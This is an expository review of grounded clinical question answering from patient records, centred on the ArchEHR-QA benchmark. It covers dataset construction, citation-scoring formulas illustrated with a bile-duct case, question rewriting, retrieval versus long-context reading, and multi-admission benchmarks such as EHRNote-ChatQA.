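# Answering clinical questions from patient records with cited evidence: sentence selection, citation and unsupported claims

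## Answering a question from a clinical note: the task, the data and the citation score

Clinical question answering from patient records means answering a question about one patient from the electronic health record (the record, for short) that a hospital or clinic keeps on that patient. Part of the record is structured data, such as laboratory values and medication lists. Much of the rest is clinical notes, the free text in which clinicians describe what happened to the patient and why. A hospital stay usually ends with a note called a discharge summary, which describes the whole stay. A question answering system takes a question and part of the record and writes a reply. Newer systems also cite the note sentences the reply is based on, so that a reader can check it.

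Clinicians ask such questions when they need a fact from a patient's history to make a decision, and patients ask them to understand their own care. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (Bardhan, Roberts and Wang, 2024) reviewed 47 papers on the task and explained why it differs from answering general medical questions. A system that answers from journal articles can rely on the consensus among many of them, which a patient's record usually doesn't offer. The language of records is also harder to interpret because abbreviations such as "pt" can mean either the patient or physical therapy. Datasets are scarce because privacy law keeps researchers from accessing most records. The makers of the most widely used dataset, emrQA, produced 455,837 question-answer pairs by filling templates such as "what is the dosage of ___" with drug names and other terms from existing annotations,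 but hardly any patient writes questions in that form.

Patients can read their records and message their doctors through websites called patient portals. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Arndt and colleagues which found that patients' requests for medical advice had risen by 55% since 2019, and the time physicians spend on their inboxes by 24%. The usual proposal is a system that helps clinicians write their replies. This saves time only if checking a draft is quicker than writing one, and a large part of the case for citations is that they make checking quicker.

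### Grounding, faithfulness and factuality

In this field, a citation links a statement in the answer to one or more sentences of the note. Grounding is the wider practice of tying each statement in an answer to specific passages of the supplied record, though definitions vary slightly in strictness. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes it as citing segments of the input to support a response. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) requires a passage for every claim. The stricter definition is more useful to a clinician, because a single unsupported sentence can cause harm even if the rest of the answer is well cited.

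An answer is faithful if it agrees with the record the system received, and factual if it agrees with the truth about the patient and about medicine, whatever the record contains. Suppose a patient asks which drug she is allergic to. Her discharge summary lists penicillin by mistake, and she is actually allergic to sulfa drugs. If the system replies "penicillin" and cites the right line of the note, its answer is faithful but not factual. The citation also makes the error more convincing, because anyone who checks it will find penicillin listed there.

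The system might also add that most people with a penicillin allergy on file turn out to tolerate the drug. This is true in general medicine, but nothing in the note supports it, so it is an unsupported claim. Such claims are commonly called "hallucinations", a term that fits this example badly because it suggests falsehood. If the system had instead replied "sulfa drugs, not penicillin", the reply would have been true but would have contradicted the record. Checking an answer against the note tests only whether the answer is faithful to it. Checking whether the note itself is right requires the patient, the clinician or another part of the record.

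### How researchers built ArchEHR-QA

Most of the public evidence on cited answers from clinical notes comes from one benchmark, ArchEHR-QA (pronounced "Archer"). Sarvesh Soni and Dina Demner-Fushman of the US National Library of Medicine created it by joining two separate sources, because no public resource contained both patients' own questions and those patients' records (*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, 2026).

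The questions came from posts on HealthCareMagic.com, a public health forum, and the notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of de-identified hospital records. The researchers filtered the posts for words such as "admitted", "emergency room" and "ICU" to find people who had recently been in hospital. They then matched each post with discharge summaries. Because forum users and clinicians use different words for the same thing, the researchers first added standard diagnosis descriptions to both texts, using the language model Llama 3.3 70B to supply those for the posts. BM25, a keyword-ranking algorithm, then returned candidate notes, and the two researchers read the top ten for each post and kept those that could serve as evidence. If a detail in the post conflicted with the note, they edited the post as little as possible, without changing the note or what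 the person wanted to know.

Together with a licensed clinician they next rewrote each post as a short question of the kind a clinician would set out to answer. They also labelled every sentence of the note. An essential sentence is one the answer must cite, a supplementary sentence is one it may cite, and a not-relevant sentence is one it should not cite. Other clinicians, hired for the purpose, revised the labels and wrote a reference answer of about 75 words. (Reviewers changed a fair number of labels along the way, most often from essential to supplementary.)

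The dataset paper covers 134 cases, 104 from intensive care and 30 from emergency departments. The excerpts average 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. To keep the excerpts short, the researchers cut paragraphs with no relevant sentences, except a few that gave useful context. This makes the task somewhat easier, because about a quarter of the sentences in an excerpt are essential, and that share would be lower in a full discharge summary and far lower in a whole record.

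*ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes the current release, which adds 33 cases for a total of 167: 20 for development, 100 from the 2025 test set and 47 in a newer test set for 2026. In *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026) count 21 note sentences per case in the development set, 26 in the older test set and 34 in the newer one. In the 2025 overview, development cases have 1.3 supplementary sentences on average and test cases have 5.5. A team that tunes its system on the development cases is therefore using shorter notes with fewer borderline sentences than it will meet in the test.

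### A worked case: bile-duct sludge

In one case from the 2025 overview, a patient with severe abdominal pain spent 15 days in intensive care and learned that there was sludge in the common bile duct, the tube that carries bile to the gut. The patient was taking Udiliv, a drug that makes bile less likely to form stones. A doctor then advised ERCP (endoscopic retrograde cholangiopancreatography), a procedure in which a doctor passes a flexible tube through the mouth to reach the bile duct. The patient asks whether the medicine would have flushed the sludge out and whether ERCP was the only cure. The clinician's version of the question is "Why was ERCP recommended to him over continuing a medication-based treatment?"

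The table below paraphrases the excerpt's eight sentences and gives their labels. It also shows which sentences are cited in the clinician's reference answer and in a sample system answer that the overview prints beside it.

| No. | Content of the note sentence | Label | Clinician cites | Sample answer cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | During ERCP, doctors placed a stent in the bile duct to drain a blockage of stones and sludge | essential | yes | yes |
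| 2 | The patient's blood clotted too slowly (a high INR), so they did not cut the duct opening or remove stones | supplementary | no | no |
| 3 | Pus drained from the duct; the advice was at least a week of the intravenous antibiotic Zosyn | not relevant | no | yes |
| 4 | Doctors stopped another antibiotic, vancomycin | not relevant | no | no |
| 5 | Liver tests and bilirubin kept rising, so the patient went back for a second ERCP | essential | yes | no |
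| 6 | The second ERCP showed sludge and stones blocking the stent | essential | yes | no |
| 7 | With clotting back to normal, doctors cut the duct opening and took out several stones and the stent | essential | yes | yes |
| 8 | A final X-ray of the ducts showed nothing left in them | supplementary | no | yes |

In the clinician's answer, doctors first used ERCP to place a stent to relieve the blockage. The liver tests did not improve, and a second ERCP showed that the stent was blocked. The doctors then removed the stones and the stent. The shorter sample answer gives the reason for recommending ERCP, that medication alone might not clear the blockage, and describes the procedure in one sentence. It ends with the antibiotic, which is described as managing the infection but not as clearing the sludge.

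This case also shows the dataset's main weakness, which is that the person who wrote the post is not the person in the note. The clinician's question has "him" while the note has "her", which is harmless. A bigger problem is that the question is about Udiliv, and the excerpt doesn't mention Udiliv or any other drug for dissolving sludge. The clinician's answer therefore explains what ERCP achieved and doesn't address the question about medicine. Patients who write through a portal ask about their own stay, so their record would probably list the drug they ask about. Some of the gaps between question and note in ArchEHR-QA therefore come from how posts were matched to notes.

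The organisers warned on the 2025 ArchEHR-QA task site that the notes might not fully answer a question, and called this a natural scenario. Real notes also leave plenty of questions open, but nobody has shown that the gaps in matched pairs resemble those in real pairs. These gaps could make the benchmark harder than a real inbox, but the light editing of the posts makes it easier by removing clashes that would otherwise have confused a system. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The benchmark also covers only intensive care and emergency patients, and supplies a single excerpt per question.

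### One task in 2025, four in 2026

Soni and Demner-Fushman have run ArchEHR-QA twice as a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same test cases and the organisers score the output. In the single task of 2025, a system received the patient's question, the clinician's version and the numbered note excerpt, and returned an answer of at most 75 words with citations to note sentences. The answer was meant to be in a professional register, because the organisers assumed a later step would simplify it for patients. They computed a citation score, called "Factuality", and a "Relevance" score, which combined several measures of how closely the text resembled a reference, and ranked submissions by the average of the two. Twenty-nine teams submitted 75 systems, and 24 teams described theirs.

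The organisers divided the 2026 work into four subtasks with separate leaderboards. Teams may enter any combination of subtasks, according to the ArchEHR-QA call for participation. The table adds details from participating teams' papers.

| Subtask | The system receives | The system returns | Test cases | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question interpretation | patient's question | clinician-style question, at most 15 words | 47 | mean of four text-similarity scores |
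| 2. Evidence identification | both questions, numbered note excerpt | the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer | 47 | strict micro F1 |
| 3. Answer generation | both questions, note excerpt | answer of at most 75 words | 47 | mean of six text-similarity scores |
| 4. Evidence alignment | both questions, note excerpt, clinician's answer in numbered sentences | links from each answer sentence to its supporting note sentences | 147 | micro F1 over links |

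The organisers released the test data in stages. The order matters because the solution to one subtask is part of the input to another. The clinician's question is the target of Subtask 1 and an input to Subtask 2, and the clinician's answer is the target of Subtask 3 and an input to Subtask 4. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) report in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that systems did not receive any of the note in the Subtask 1 test.

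Splitting the task makes it much easier to see where a system fails, but it also means that the 2026 leaderboards no longer score the citations a system attaches to its own answer, which the organisers scored in 2025. Subtask 3 rewards resemblance to a clinician's answer, and Subtask 4 tests whether a system can find the support for sentences that a clinician wrote. Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, remark that a real deployment would feed the system's own answer into the alignment step. An aligner that scores well on clinicians' sentences, most of which have support in the note, could still do badly on a model's sentences, which may have none. Soni and Demner-Fushman presented their overview of the 2026 edition on 12 May 2026 at CL4Health, a workshop on language processing for patients.

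### The citation score

The citation score compares two sets of note sentences. Let $C$ be the set of sentences that an answer cites anywhere in its text, and let $E$ be the set of essential sentences. Citation precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and citation recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites:

$$P = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}$$

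F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Strict scoring compares the sentences an answer cites with the essential sentences. In the bile-duct case, the sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8, and the essential sentences are 1, 5, 6 and 7. Sentences 1 and 7 are in both sets, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 0.50, which leaderboards print as 50.0.

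Lenient scoring also credits supplementary sentences. Soni and Demner-Fushman's dataset paper defines it by replacing $E$ with the union of the essential and supplementary sentences, which in the bile-duct case is sentences 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Three of the sample answer's four citations are in this set of six, so its precision rises to 3/4, its recall is 3/6, and its F1 is 0.60.

The name "lenient" is misleading, because under this definition an answer loses recall for every supplementary sentence it leaves out. The clinician's answer cites only the four essential sentences and has a strict F1 of 1.00, but its lenient recall is 4/6 and its lenient F1 is 0.80. Terse systems also had lower lenient than strict scores in the 2025 results. For example, the organisers' baseline, Llama 3.3 70B with a plain prompt and no examples, had a strict F1 of 43.7 and a lenient F1 of 35.9.

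The calculation seems to have changed in 2026. The 2025 tables give different values for strict and lenient recall, for example 72.0 strict and 57.4 lenient for the winning team, LAMAR. In the 2026 Subtask 2 results that Majeedi and colleagues reproduce, the two values are identical for all six teams listed, which would be very unlikely under the definition above.

The development figures that Arvan and colleagues report suggest an explanation. Their system, built on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had a recall of 81.82% under both strict and lenient scoring, while its precision was 55.62% under strict scoring and 62.66% under lenient. These percentages fit a system that found 99 of 121 essential sentences, with 178 cited sentences counted under strict scoring and 158 under lenient. It seems from this arithmetic that the new calculation excludes supplementary sentences (20 cited ones here) from both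 precision and recall, so citing one doesn't affect the score. However, Arvan and colleagues still describe lenient scoring as a comparison with the union of essential and supplementary sentences.

If the inference is right, the sample answer's lenient F1 in the bile-duct case would be 0.57, not 0.60. The table gives the F1 of three answers to that case under each rule.

| Citations in the answer | Strict | Lenient, 2025 definition | Lenient, as the 2026 figures imply |
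|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answer: 1, 3, 7, 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Clinician's answer: 1, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| All eight sentences | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The newer rule is arguably better, since it takes "may cite" literally. But lenient scores from the two years are not comparable, and the change also affects how to interpret a single year's results. Hosen and colleagues' system, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 58.4 under strict scoring and 75.7 under lenient scoring. Under the 2025 definition, these scores would mean that 17% of its cited sentences were supplementary and 24% were not relevant. Under the rule that the 2026 figures imply, about 23% were supplementary and 19% were not relevant.

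In the last row of the table, an answer that cites every sentence beats the sample answer under all three rules, even though its citations don't help the reader know where to look. The bile-duct excerpt overstates this problem because it is unusually rich in essential sentences. On the 2025 test set, where about a quarter of the sentences are essential, citing every sentence of every excerpt would give a strict F1 of about 40. The Llama baseline's 43.7 is barely above that score, and five of the 24 systems in the final 2025 table fall below it. LAMAR's winning 58.8 is therefore less impressive than it would be on a scale that started from zero.

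F1 scores can be averaged over many cases in two ways. Micro averaging pools the sentences of all cases and computes one precision, recall and F1 from the totals. Macro averaging computes an F1 for each case and takes the mean. For example, suppose one case has two essential sentences and a system cites exactly those two, while another has twelve and the system cites twelve sentences, three of them correct. The F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.25, so the macro F1 is 0.63. The pooled totals are 5 correct out of 14 cited and 14 essential, so the micro F1 is 0.36. Cases with long notes and many essential sentences dominate a micro average, while a macro average counts each patient equally. The organisers rank by strict micro F1. The choice has made little difference at the top. The GPT-4.1 system from Majeedi and colleagues, which won Subtask 2 in 2026, had a strict F1 of 63.7 micro and 64.8 macro.

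All of these numbers depend on the labels, which changed during the 2025 competition. The organisers first scored the submissions against preliminary labels, then rescored them after reconciling the annotators' disagreements. For one team, DMIS Lab, strict precision fell from 57.9 to 42.1 and strict recall rose from 59.3 to 70.7. Because relabelling can shift scores this much, a difference of a point or two between systems means little.

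The benchmark calls its citation score "Factuality", but the formula measures neither the truth of an answer nor its faithfulness. It uses only the numbers of the cited sentences, pooled over the whole answer, so moving a citation from the right statement to the wrong one does not change the score. It also leaves out statements without a citation, and according to the 2025 task site, the evaluation might ignore unsupported sentences.

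An earlier sample answer to the bile-duct case on that site shows how the citation score can miss unsupported claims. It opens with a concession that medicines can sometimes help with bile-duct sludge. That may well be true, but it appears nowhere in the note and has no citation. The answer still gets a perfect strict F1 of 1.00 because it cites sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 elsewhere, though at well over 75 words it would have broken the length limit.

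Subtask 4 of 2026 fixes part of this problem. It calculates precision and recall over links, each between one answer sentence and one note sentence, instead of over cited sentences. The clinician's bile-duct answer has five links, one per answer sentence, with note sentence 1 supporting the first two. A system that found the right four note sentences but attached them to the wrong answer sentences would score 1.00 under the 2025 formula and could score zero under the 2026 one. However, Yurt and colleagues found that linking every answer sentence to every note sentence does not bring recall to 100% in the official script, although it would under the textbook formula.

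## Interpreting the question and finding the relevant part of the record

ArchEHR-QA systems work from a short excerpt of the record, and in most subtasks they also receive a question that a clinician has already formulated. A system behind a patient portal receives only a message and the full record, so it has to identify the question in the message and find the relevant part of the record.

### From a message to a question

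Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, report that the forum posts average 91 words, with the longest at 440, while the clinicians' versions average 10.5. Subtask 1 of the 2026 competition asked systems to do this shortening in at most 15 words. Thirteen teams entered. The overall score averages four measures:

- ROUGE-Lsum counts the words that two texts share in the same order.
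- BERTScore compares word meanings through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to text so that similar meanings get similar numbers.
- AlignScore is a trained model's estimate of how well one text supports the other.
- MEDCON compares the medical concepts in the two texts.

Majeedi and colleagues list the top five teams.

| Team | Overall | MEDCON | AlignScore | BERTScore | ROUGE-Lsum |
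|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthNLP_Retrievers | 31.2 | 18.7 | 24.0 | 46.8 | 35.3 |
| KPSCMI | 30.8 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 41.0 | 27.8 |
| OptiMed | 29.9 | 19.9 | 27.7 | 43.1 | 28.8 |
| Neural1.5 | 28.9 | 25.6 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 31.3 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 27.1 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 40.6 | 28.2 |

Two good questions can share few words, so a best score of 31.2 out of 100 doesn't mean that most of the questions were bad. Missing information also limited the scores, and better prompts can't supply it. The dataset's makers wrote their versions after matching each post with a note, so they knew what the note could answer. The competing systems saw only the post, so if it raised three concerns, they had to guess which one the clinician had picked.

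Hosen and colleagues won with a simple prompt that gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the role of a clinical administrative assistant and three worked examples. They forbade preambles and diagnostic language, standardised the pronouns, and cut anything after the fifteenth word. Adding the examples raised the mean of the four scores on the development cases from 18.7 to 29.5, a much larger difference than the 4.1 points between first and fifth place. The examples seem to come from those same development cases, which would inflate that score slightly, but the test score was even higher. The model probably learned from the examples how the organisers' clinicians like to phrase a question. The team's lead over KPSCMI, 0.4 points on 47 cases, is too small to support their claim that it was decisive.

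Majeedi and colleagues used software to write the prompt for their system, Neural1.5, which runs on GPT-4.1. They used DSPy, a framework in which a developer specifies the inputs, outputs and rules of a step. Their rules were to keep the names of drugs, procedures and conditions exactly as written, to refer to the patient as "him", "her" or "the patient", and to follow patterns such as "Why was [X] recommended to him/her?". An optimiser called MIPROv2 proposed instructions and sets of examples, tried combinations on the development cases, and used the results to choose what to try next. The score it maximised gave 60% of the weight to agreement in meaning with the clinician's question, 25% to keeping key terms and 15% to the form of the question.

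The key-term rule seems to have worked, since Neural1.5 had the second-best MEDCON score. The largest part of the objective, a language model's rating of agreement in meaning, worked less well. It was used as a stand-in for AlignScore, but the system's actual AlignScore was the lowest of the top five, so the optimiser was evidently maximising a poor substitute.

### What rewriting can lose

HealthNLP_Retrievers won despite having the lowest MEDCON score in the table, and Hosen and colleagues illustrate the low score with an example. A patient described a "dull to deep pain" and listed trihexyphenidyl, thorazine and cocaine. The clinician's question included the drugs, while the system's question about potential causes of persistent chest pain reads well but omits them, even though they were the most useful clue.

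Shortening the patient's message also affects the search for evidence. When Hosen and colleagues searched the development notes with the patient's own message, they found 74.4% of the essential sentences, at a precision of 50.6%. With the short clinician-style question, they found 64.5%, at a precision of 61.4%. They preferred the short question because its F1 was higher (62.9 against 60.2). But they had designed this step to favour recall, reasoning that missed evidence has serious consequences in healthcare, and by that standard the case for the long message is stronger.

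A clinician's rewrite can change what the family is asking. In one ArchEHR-QA case, a family writes about a mother with liver cirrhosis who spent ten days in intensive care, where doctors drained about a litre and a half of fluid from her chest. The fluid is now coming back, her doctor has suggested a liver transplant, and the family asks for the best way to cure her. The clinician rewrote this as "Is she getting any treatment for the swelling?"

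Llama 4's answer listed her two diuretics, Lasix and spironolactone, with their doses, and included that doctors will monitor her weight and urine output. Its citations were sound, and it was one of the two answers that scored highest for similarity to the clinician's. In their review, Soni and Demner-Fushman marked it down for omitting the drainage procedure and the follow-up with liver specialists. Neither the system's answer nor the clinician's mentions a cure or the transplant, so the family would get a well-supported answer to a different question from the one they asked.

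Soni and Demner-Fushman print three other cases in full, and in each one the rewritten question is narrower than the original. They chose all four for their extreme scores, so the cases may not be typical.

| The family asks | The clinician's question | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Were the antibiotics my mother had in hospital necessary? | "Why was she given antibiotics during her hospital stay?" | whether she needed them |
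| What are the chances of survival after bowel surgery, septicaemia and a second operation, and what are the consequences? | "What is the expected course of recovery after surgery and septicemia?" | the chances of survival |
| Is my husband taking his tuberculosis tablets in the right order? He also has a fever. | "Is there a specified order to take the prescribed medications?" | the fever |

Most of these changes are sensible, because a discharge summary records what doctors did and why, and rarely contains a prognosis or a comparison of cures. The clinician who answered the first question also returned to the family's wording and concluded that the antibiotics were necessary. The omission of the husband's fever is more worrying, because he has tuberculous meningitis and a doctor would want to know about it, yet neither the clinician's answer nor the system's mentions it.

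Automatic scores can't detect such losses, because the reference answers address the rewritten question. One simple safeguard is to keep the original message beside the short question until the answer is finished, so that the answer can include a note on any part of the message left unanswered. ArchEHR-QA provides both versions for answer generation, but Hosen and colleagues included only the short question in their answer-writing prompt.

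### Cutting down a long record

The ArchEHR-QA organisers trimmed the benchmark's record excerpts by hand to an average of 381 words, so systems are scored on text in which someone has already found the right note and the right part of it. Real records are far longer. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025) studied hospital stays of at least a week at a US hospital. In two of its three samples, a stay averaged about 110 notes and 75,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read, each roughly three quarters of an English word). The longest stay in the third sample had 1.4 million tokens.

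The usual way to cut a record down is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software splits the notes into pieces, ranks them against the question and passes the best ones to the language model. A single sentence is the natural unit for a citation, but it often makes little sense without its neighbours, so most systems search larger pieces. Myers and colleagues used overlapping pieces of 128 tokens. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) used pieces of 512 tokens and combined several ways of ranking them.

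Their pipeline begins with a keyword search by BM25, which scores a piece $d$ against the words $q_i$ of the question:

$$S(d) = \sum_i \mathrm{IDF}(q_i)\,\frac{f_i\,(k_1+1)}{f_i + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of times the word occurs in the piece, $|d|$ is the length of the piece and $L$ is the average length. IDF is large for rare words, so a drug name counts for more than "patient". The constant $k_1$ limits the benefit of repeating a word, and $b$ sets the penalty for long pieces.

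Keyword search fails when patients and clinicians use different words, such as "pelvic" and "inferior perineal". The pipeline therefore also runs an embedding search, which ranks pieces by the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding and theirs. It merges the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d) = \frac{1}{k + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)} + \frac{1}{k + r_{\text{embedding}}(d)}$$

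where $r$ is the rank of the piece in each list. With $k = 60$, a common choice, a piece that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0317 and beats one that ranks first and tenth, at 0.0307. A slower model then reranks the survivors. For each token of the question it finds the best-matching token in the piece, and it adds up these matches. Finally, the software sorts the chosen pieces by date, so that the language model reads them as a timeline. In a variant, it replaces each piece with the whole note that contains it.

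### Retrieval compared with reading everything

Many models can now take in the record of an entire hospital stay, which raises the question of whether retrieval is still worthwhile. Myers and colleagues tested this on three tasks: listing a patient's scans, dating courses of antibiotics and naming the main diagnoses. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini. The antibiotic score measures the overlap between predicted and true dates, where 1 is a perfect match.

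| Input | Scans (F1) | Antibiotic dates (overlap) | Diagnoses (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 retrieved pieces, about 8,000 tokens | 73.5 | 0.59 | 39.8 |
| Most recent notes, up to 8,000 tokens | 22.2 | 0.55 | 41.4 |
| Most recent notes, up to 64,000 tokens | 68.2 | 0.66 | 41.9 |
| Most recent notes, up to 128,000 tokens | 77.0 | 0.61 | 41.3 |

Taking only the latest notes works poorly when the evidence could be anywhere in the stay, as with scans. It does no harm for diagnoses, probably because clinicians repeat them in note after note. The problem is worse across admissions. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on synthetic doctor-patient dialogues that other researchers had derived from MIMIC-IV, with an average of 29.5 admissions per patient. When Qwen3-8B was given only the most recent admissions, its accuracy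 was 83.8% if the evidence was within the last few admissions and 36.1% if it was more than 20 admissions back. With a mixture of retrieved passages and extracted facts, its accuracy on that older evidence was 61.1%.

Retrieval and full reading give much closer results. In the table, retrieving 60 pieces scores within four points of the 128,000-token input on scans, and the model reads only a small fraction as much text. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, found the same on real German records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. They compared the open model gpt-oss-120b's answers to 469 questions with the consensus of specialists. Agreement was 75.4% with repeated rounds of retrieval, 75.8% with full reading and 71.5% with a single round of retrieval.

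Akinrele and colleagues report a much larger advantage for retrieval. Average accuracy on answerable questions was 61.9% with retrieved passages and 44.8% with the full history. Most of that gap comes from one model, Mistral-7B, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of 1,000 questions when it received the full history. Without Mistral-7B, the averages are 60.0% with retrieval and 57.4% with the full history. For the two models whose context window could hold every history, the difference was about a percentage point or less, with retrieval better for one model and the full history better for the other.

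The type of question matters more than is apparent from these averages. AlMannaa and colleagues compared the two methods on 185 questions about patients with histories of more than 8,000 tokens. Retrieval did better on questions about discharge status and the clinical course (29 questions to 13, with the rest tied), and the methods tied on questions about specific facts such as drugs and laboratory values. Full reading did better on questions about change over time (22 to 15). The numbers are small, but an advantage for full reading on these questions is plausible, because a model can't detect that a dose rose and fell again if the search returns only the first and last mention.

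Moll and colleagues got better results with an agent, a system in which the model plans its own searches. For each question, the agent picks written instructions for that type of question, plans its steps and keeps a list of what it has found and what is missing. It searches by document type and date until it has enough evidence. The agent reached 79.6% agreement with the specialists. It was only one point better than full reading on simple lookups, but it led by 65.1% to 55.7% on questions that apply clinical criteria to evidence from several documents and dates. In the ten patients with the longest records, the lead was 13.5 points. Those records exceed about 245,000 tokens, which put full reading at a disadvantage because the researchers filled the model's context window from the newest document backwards and left out the oldest ones.

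When Moll and colleagues removed the agent's library of written instructions, agreement fell by 3.0 points. Removing the date and type filters, the memory or the planning step lowered it by at most 0.4 points in each case. Knowing how a haematologist would approach the question therefore seems to have helped the agent more than its search tools did. Clinically significant errors remained in 7.0% of the agent's answers.

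Search can also miss evidence, and sometimes the record doesn't contain it. Myers and colleagues' systems missed relevant information for 32% of the antibiotics when they retrieved 20 pieces of text. For 22.4% of the antibiotics the researchers analysed, the notes didn't contain the full answer, so no method of reading them could have found it. The most common reason was that the patient had come from another hospital.

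The choice of method also affects how accurately a system cites its evidence. Akinrele and colleagues checked whether the models cited the admission that held the evidence. F1 averaged 46.1 with retrieved passages and 21.2 with the full history. Mistral's failures explain part of the difference, but even if Mistral scored zero with the full history, the other three models would average only about 28. A model given a few dated passages has fewer admissions to choose from. All four comparisons used models that were small or more than a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may well use long inputs better.

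### Questions over successive discharge summaries

Two related benchmarks test whether models can answer questions using records from several admissions. The earlier one, *EHRNoteQA* (Kweon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), has 962 questions, each about a different patient from MIMIC-IV. Each patient has one to three discharge summaries, totalling up to 7,000 tokens. GPT-4 drafted the questions with five answer options each, and three clinicians revised them, changing 338 of the correct answers.

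The multiple-choice format makes the test easier than it looks. When AlMannaa and colleagues withheld every note, the reasoning model QwQ 32B still chose the right option 59% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They attribute this to memorised notes. However, when it had to write its own answer without notes, it scored under 3% for correctness, so it seems more likely that the wrong options were easy to rule out.

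*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to conversations. The benchmark covers 967 patients with one to five discharge summaries each. A model receives all of a patient's summaries and then a series of linked questions, such as what symptoms led to the admission, what the tests showed and whether the same symptoms caused the next admission. To test whether the model can identify its evidence, the benchmark follows each of the 8,036 content questions with one about the source of the answer, for a total of 16,072 questions.

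The options for the source question identify notes by number and date, and sections by header, such as "Brief Hospital Course" or "Discharge Medications". The correct option is the smallest set of sections that fully supports the answer. The wrong ones list irrelevant sections, cover only part of the answer, mix relevant and irrelevant sections, or add unnecessary sections to the correct set. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted everything, and 12 medical experts reviewed the drafts, with one expert per patient. They corrected 5.3% of the answers marked as correct for source questions but only 1.3% for content questions, so the drafting model evidently also made more errors on sources.

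A model gets a paired point only if it answers both the content question and its source question correctly. The strictest score counts a patient only if the model gets every pair for that patient right. Kim and colleagues tested 24 models, and the table shows seven of them.

| Model | Content (%) | Source (%) | Both (%) | Every pair right (% of patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 97.9 | 93.2 | 91.7 | 52.1 |
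| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 88.4 | 87.4 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.9 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 92.8 | 78.5 | 73.7 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.9 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 88.1 | 70.7 | 63.0 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 83.0 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 0.2 |

Across the 24 models, source accuracy was on average 22 points lower than content accuracy. GPT-5.4 answered almost every content question correctly but still chose the wrong source about one time in nine. MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with medical training, did worse than the general model on every measure. Longer histories made the task harder, and paired accuracy was on average 8.7 points lower for patients with five summaries than for patients with one.

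Kim and colleagues conclude that errors compound over a conversation. On average, models answered 83.3% of content questions correctly after a correct answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. Some carry-over is likely because the researchers wrote some of the wrong options as continuations of earlier mistakes, but a confusing record would also produce consecutive errors. Carry-over isn't needed to explain the low figures in the last column. A patient has 8.3 question pairs on average, and if GPT-5.4 made errors independently at the same rate, it would make no mistakes for about 33% of patients, slightly fewer than the 38.5% it achieved.

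Choosing a source from five options is easier than finding one. Kim and colleagues had models write their answers and sources freely for a sample of 200 patients, and GPT-5.4 judged the results. The models ranked in much the same order as before (the correlation was 0.93 for sources), but a similar ranking doesn't mean that they were as accurate as before. Citing a header is also much less precise than citing a sentence number, as in ArchEHR-QA. The "Brief Hospital Course" alone may describe weeks of treatment, and a reader checking one statement still has to search through it.

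## Choosing the supporting sentences

After a search narrows a record to a short excerpt, a system must still choose the sentences the answer depends on. Subtask 2 of the 2026 competition tested this step separately, on 47 cases with 1,596 note sentences. The percentages several teams published are all consistent with a total of 457 essential sentences, or 28.6%. A program that returned every sentence would therefore have had a strict F1 of about 44.5, compared with 63.7 for the winning entry.

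### Similarity thresholds and fine-tuned classifiers

The cheapest method scores each note sentence $s_i$ by its similarity to the question $q$ and keeps the sentences above a cutoff $t$:

$$\hat{E} = \{\, s_i : \mathrm{sim}(q, s_i) > t \,\}$$

The similarity is usually the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the sentence, and developers choose the cutoff $t$ by trying different values on labelled cases. The alternative is to train a classifier, usually a small BERT-style encoder, to label the text. A cross-encoder reads the question and the sentence together, so it can relate individual words in one to words in the other. An embedding model can't do this because it processes them separately, but it needs labelled examples only to set the cutoff.

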